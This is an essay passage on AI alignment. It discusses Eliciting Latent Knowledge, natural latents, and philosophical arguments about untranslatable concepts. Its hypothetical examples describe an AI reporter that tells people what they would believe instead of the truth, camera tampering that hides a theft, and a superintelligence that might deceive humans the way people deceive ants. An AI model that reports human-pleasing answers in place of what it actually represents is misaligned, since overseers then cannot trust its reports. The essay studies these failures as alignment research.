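Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turn the problem into a question about training. Their report for the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, imagines an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system works as follows:

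1. A predictor receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good.
3. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of, and carries them out.

Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. One sequence might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it on a screen in front of the camera. If both videos show a diamond on its pedestal, people will approve both plans.

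To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen internally. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

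Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, the predictor might represent what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of these descriptions fits. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

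| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hides the theft | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only the first two situations, and the reporters give the same answers in both. Training adjusts a network according to its errors on the labels, so these answers do nothing to favor the translator. Labeling mistakes make this worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 examples in predictable ways, a perfect simulator reproduces all 100 mistakes and is scored as having no errors, while a perfect translator answers those examples correctly and is scored as having 100.

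### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

One could train the reporter on harder examples, such as videos in which a person operates the vault, hides a theft from other people and then labels the video correctly. A reporter that copies an ordinary observer would fail on these examples, but one that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human operator might think of, would pass. It would still miss a theft that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows. Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to extend what people know, but the predictor may learn things that even assisted people can't discover with reasonable resources.

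Another approach is to penalize some property that the simulator has and the translator lacks. A penalty on complexity could favor the translator while the predictor is small, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the size of that human model is fixed, while the translation may become longer as the predictor grows, so beyond some point the penalty could favor the simulator.

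The researchers also consider penalizing reporters that rely on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. Their counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera and later steals the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, it is clear what people will believe, although the theft has not happened yet. A bad reporter could therefore answer before the video is complete.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters for more variable answers, since the translator distinguishes situations that look the same to people. But a reporter could earn that reward by randomizing some of its answers. A follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, concentrates on distinguishing predictions that the diamond will stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

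These counterexamples are hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that works for any model. They also find it plausible that ordinary training would produce the translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. Their argument shows that good answers to easy questions are not enough to tell whether a reporter is the translator or the simulator, but it does not show that training is more likely to produce the simulator.

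The same doubt applies to Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. They are first trained on another model's guesses, which resembles training on an observer's beliefs. They are later rewarded for good reconstructions, which doesn't guarantee that their texts are truthful.

### Correct named units and a missing fact

A unit in a named concept layer is also a kind of reporter, since it is trained on labels to output the answer to one fixed question. A unit called "diamond in the vault" could track whether the diamond is there or whether the labelers would believe it is. Testing the unit on new examples would not show which of these it tracks if the same people label them.

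The problem remains even if every unit is accurate. Suppose the layer has units for "the camera shows a diamond", "the door is shut" and "nobody is in the room", and no others. All three can be true during a hidden theft. The rule "sound the alarm if the diamond is gone" has to be implemented using these units, and the closest is the one for what the camera shows. The system can then follow the rule as implemented and still not sound the alarm when the diamond is stolen.

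A completeness score would barely reflect the gap. If the diamond is really gone in half of all cases, and the three units are wrong in only one case per 10,000, when a theft is hidden, their completeness is 0.9998 relative to a model that is always right.

Intervening on the layer doesn't help either, because its three values are already correct and a person would have nothing to change. A residual might carry information about the theft, but training a probe to detect it would require labeled examples, and people can't label thefts they don't notice.

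In this example, people could add a unit for tampering because they have that concept, but they couldn't add one for the unknown fact about transistors. Even then, they would only need to know whether the camera shows what is really in the room, which they can already ask without understanding the trick. Attaching a goal or rule to a model therefore requires translating the human concept into the model's terms. Explaining all the model's concepts to people is a much larger task and may not be necessary.

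### Natural abstractions and natural latents

Translation would be easier if very different minds tended to use the same concepts. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis says that they do. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides it into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to predictions about distant things.
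- **Human compatibility.** People use these summaries in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** A wide variety of minds and machines learn approximately the same summaries.

Similarities between the representations of trained networks offer some support for the third claim. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) add in *Natural Latents* that young children learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have identified most of a word's possible meanings before they hear it.

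The paper's main contribution is a theorem about when translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
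- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The temperature can be measured from any sizable chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about the details of a distant one.

If Λ is natural, any variables Bob uses determine it, as long as they also account for the connection between X₁ and X₂. In the exact case, redundancy means that one can compute Λ from either X₁ or X₂ and always get the same result. But X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's variables are known, so the two results are too. Two results that are always equal can be independent only if they never vary, so Bob's variables must fix the value of Λ.

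The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since either one accounts for the connection between them. So Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This is reassuring in the case of the agent that had to control a room's temperature. Its new ontology may not mention atoms, but the ontology's variables still determine the temperature if it makes the same predictions about separate chunks of the gas and explains how those chunks are related.

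The theorem also covers approximate cases. If the mediation condition fails by at most ε_med bits and each redundancy condition by at most ε_red bits, the uncertainty about Λ that remains once Bob's variables are known is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red

In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often. The two batches nearly always give the same answer, so seeing one leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the answer. Mediation holds exactly because the batches are independent once the bias is known, so the bias determines the answer to within about 0.12 bits.

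### Limits of the guarantee

In the vault example, the theorem's guarantee depends heavily on redundancy. Suppose the diamond is there half the time, and two sensors each report correctly 90% of the time, independently. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The bound is then 0.94 bits, almost the full bit of uncertainty there would be without any sensor. With 100 such sensors on each side, the bound falls practically to zero. But if a thief can make every sensor report a diamond, the readings no longer determine whether it is there, so the guarantee fails in the case where it is needed.

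One could choose different parts of the world, such as the pedestal and the robber's bag, because looking properly at either would show where the diamond is. But people and the model would then have to make the same predictions about the pedestal and the bag, and the problem arose because people could not predict what a complicated plan would do to those objects.

The theorem assumes equal predictions, which limits what it can establish about superhuman models. It can apply to everyday objects that people and models predict equally well. It does not cover a concept that lets a model predict something people can't, as when networks recognized a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina while eye doctors were only guessing. When people predict equally well and can explain the connections, their own variables already determine any natural latent the model uses. The theorem therefore helps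 more with human concepts than with the machine-only concepts that give a model its advantage.

Natural latents do not always exist, and it is unclear how many of the concepts people care about qualify. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes this work for relying on a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. A reader's comment on the post proposes honesty as a test. People who set ant traps deceive the ants, but few would call this dishonest, perhaps because they don't regard ants as partners in communication. A superintelligent system might classify people the same way. It could have a concept of honesty that predicts human conversations well but not apply it to its own dealings with us.

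The theorem also does not establish how hard the translation is to find or compute. Bob's variables might determine Alice's only through a calculation with billions of steps. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Whether a concept could be untranslatable

Some people suspect that a superhuman model could have concepts that can't be translated into human terms at all. Philosophers have debated a similar claim about people. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that we can't make sense of the idea of a language that is completely untranslatable into ours.

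Davidson first asks what would make an untranslatable language a language at all. One answer is that its sentences fit the world or the speakers' experience. Davidson replies that fitting all the evidence amounts to being true, so an alien set of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable". But he thinks we can't understand truth in another language apart from translation. He bases this on the logician Alfred Tarski's requirement that a theory of truth produce statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", where the second half translates the German sentence.

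When translation only partly fails, Davidson thinks we can recognize that a particular word has no equivalent, because the rest of the language translates well enough to make the gap visible. To interpret anyone, we have to assume that they are right about most things. If a companion points at one type of sailing boat and calls it by another type's name, we may decide that they use the word differently, or that they are mistaken. Davidson thinks we have no general principle for deciding whether such a difference is one of concepts or of beliefs.

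This fits the evidence from AlphaZero. Researchers suspect that it has unfamiliar concepts because they see it win games, and they understand what winning is. Without that shared background, they would have no reason to call a pattern in its activations a concept. But Davidson's argument is about speakers whose sentences can be true. AlphaZero doesn't produce sentences, so the argument can't show that everything AlphaZero represents has a translation. The argument is also disputed for human languages. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) holds that Davidson equivocates in moving from the absence of untranslatable languages to the absence of alternative conceptual schemes.

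Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). As Edward (2009) recounts in *Nagel on Conceivability*, Nagel imagines people whose mental age stays at nine and who could never understand some truths that other people do. Beings could exist who are as far above us as we are above them, and they might understand truths that we never could. A superhuman AI system could be such a being.

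Edward finds the reply incomplete, because it explains why the idea is natural without addressing Davidson's argument from Tarski. Edward's own example is a child who knows the rules of chess and watches a player resign. The adults explain that the opponent could force checkmate in four moves and show it on the board, but the child can't follow and never will. Yet the child has every concept in the explanation, such as king, move and checkmate. So someone's language may be able to express a truth that they can't understand. Davidson could therefore be right about what we can express, and Nagel about what we can grasp.

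### Translations that are too long or too expensive

A neural network's concepts can always be translated in the weakest sense, because every activation results from additions, multiplications and other simple operations on the input, and people have words for all of these. A complete account of one of AlphaZero's concepts would be the concept vector and the calculations that produce the activations it applies to. Just reading out a vector with 16,384 entries, at one number per second, would take over four and a half hours, and nobody could then recognize the concept in a game.

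This account specifies when the concept's score is high, but not what the concept is about. Similarly, a record of every nerve signal in a chess grandmaster's brain would not explain their plan. To use the concept, a person needs a description short enough to remember and apply to new cases. Whether one exists depends on the person, and may change as people learn new concepts from which they can build shorter descriptions.

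A usable translation might also exist but take too many resources to find. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between what a model can come to understand through training and what people could learn through science with similar computing resources. For example, Christiano and colleagues think a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might cost far more to train than one that only predicts its shape. Developers would then have an incentive to use the model that only predicts.

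It may be easier to understand a finished model than to discover independently what it has learned. The researchers compare this to people receiving the code of a simulation they live in. Working out its rules from the inside might take them tens of thousands of years, but with the code and a video of its output, they might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years. The right match might be obvious once they found it. The researchers offer this as an intuition and do not yet have a procedure for recognizing the right match in every case.

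A much shorter translation is often enough for a goal or rule. The explanation of how a thief fooled the camera might be extremely long, but the answer to "Is the diamond still there?" is one word. People who can't follow the explanation can't use it to check the answer, though, so they need some other reason to believe that the reporter is translating what the model represents rather than predicting what they would believe.
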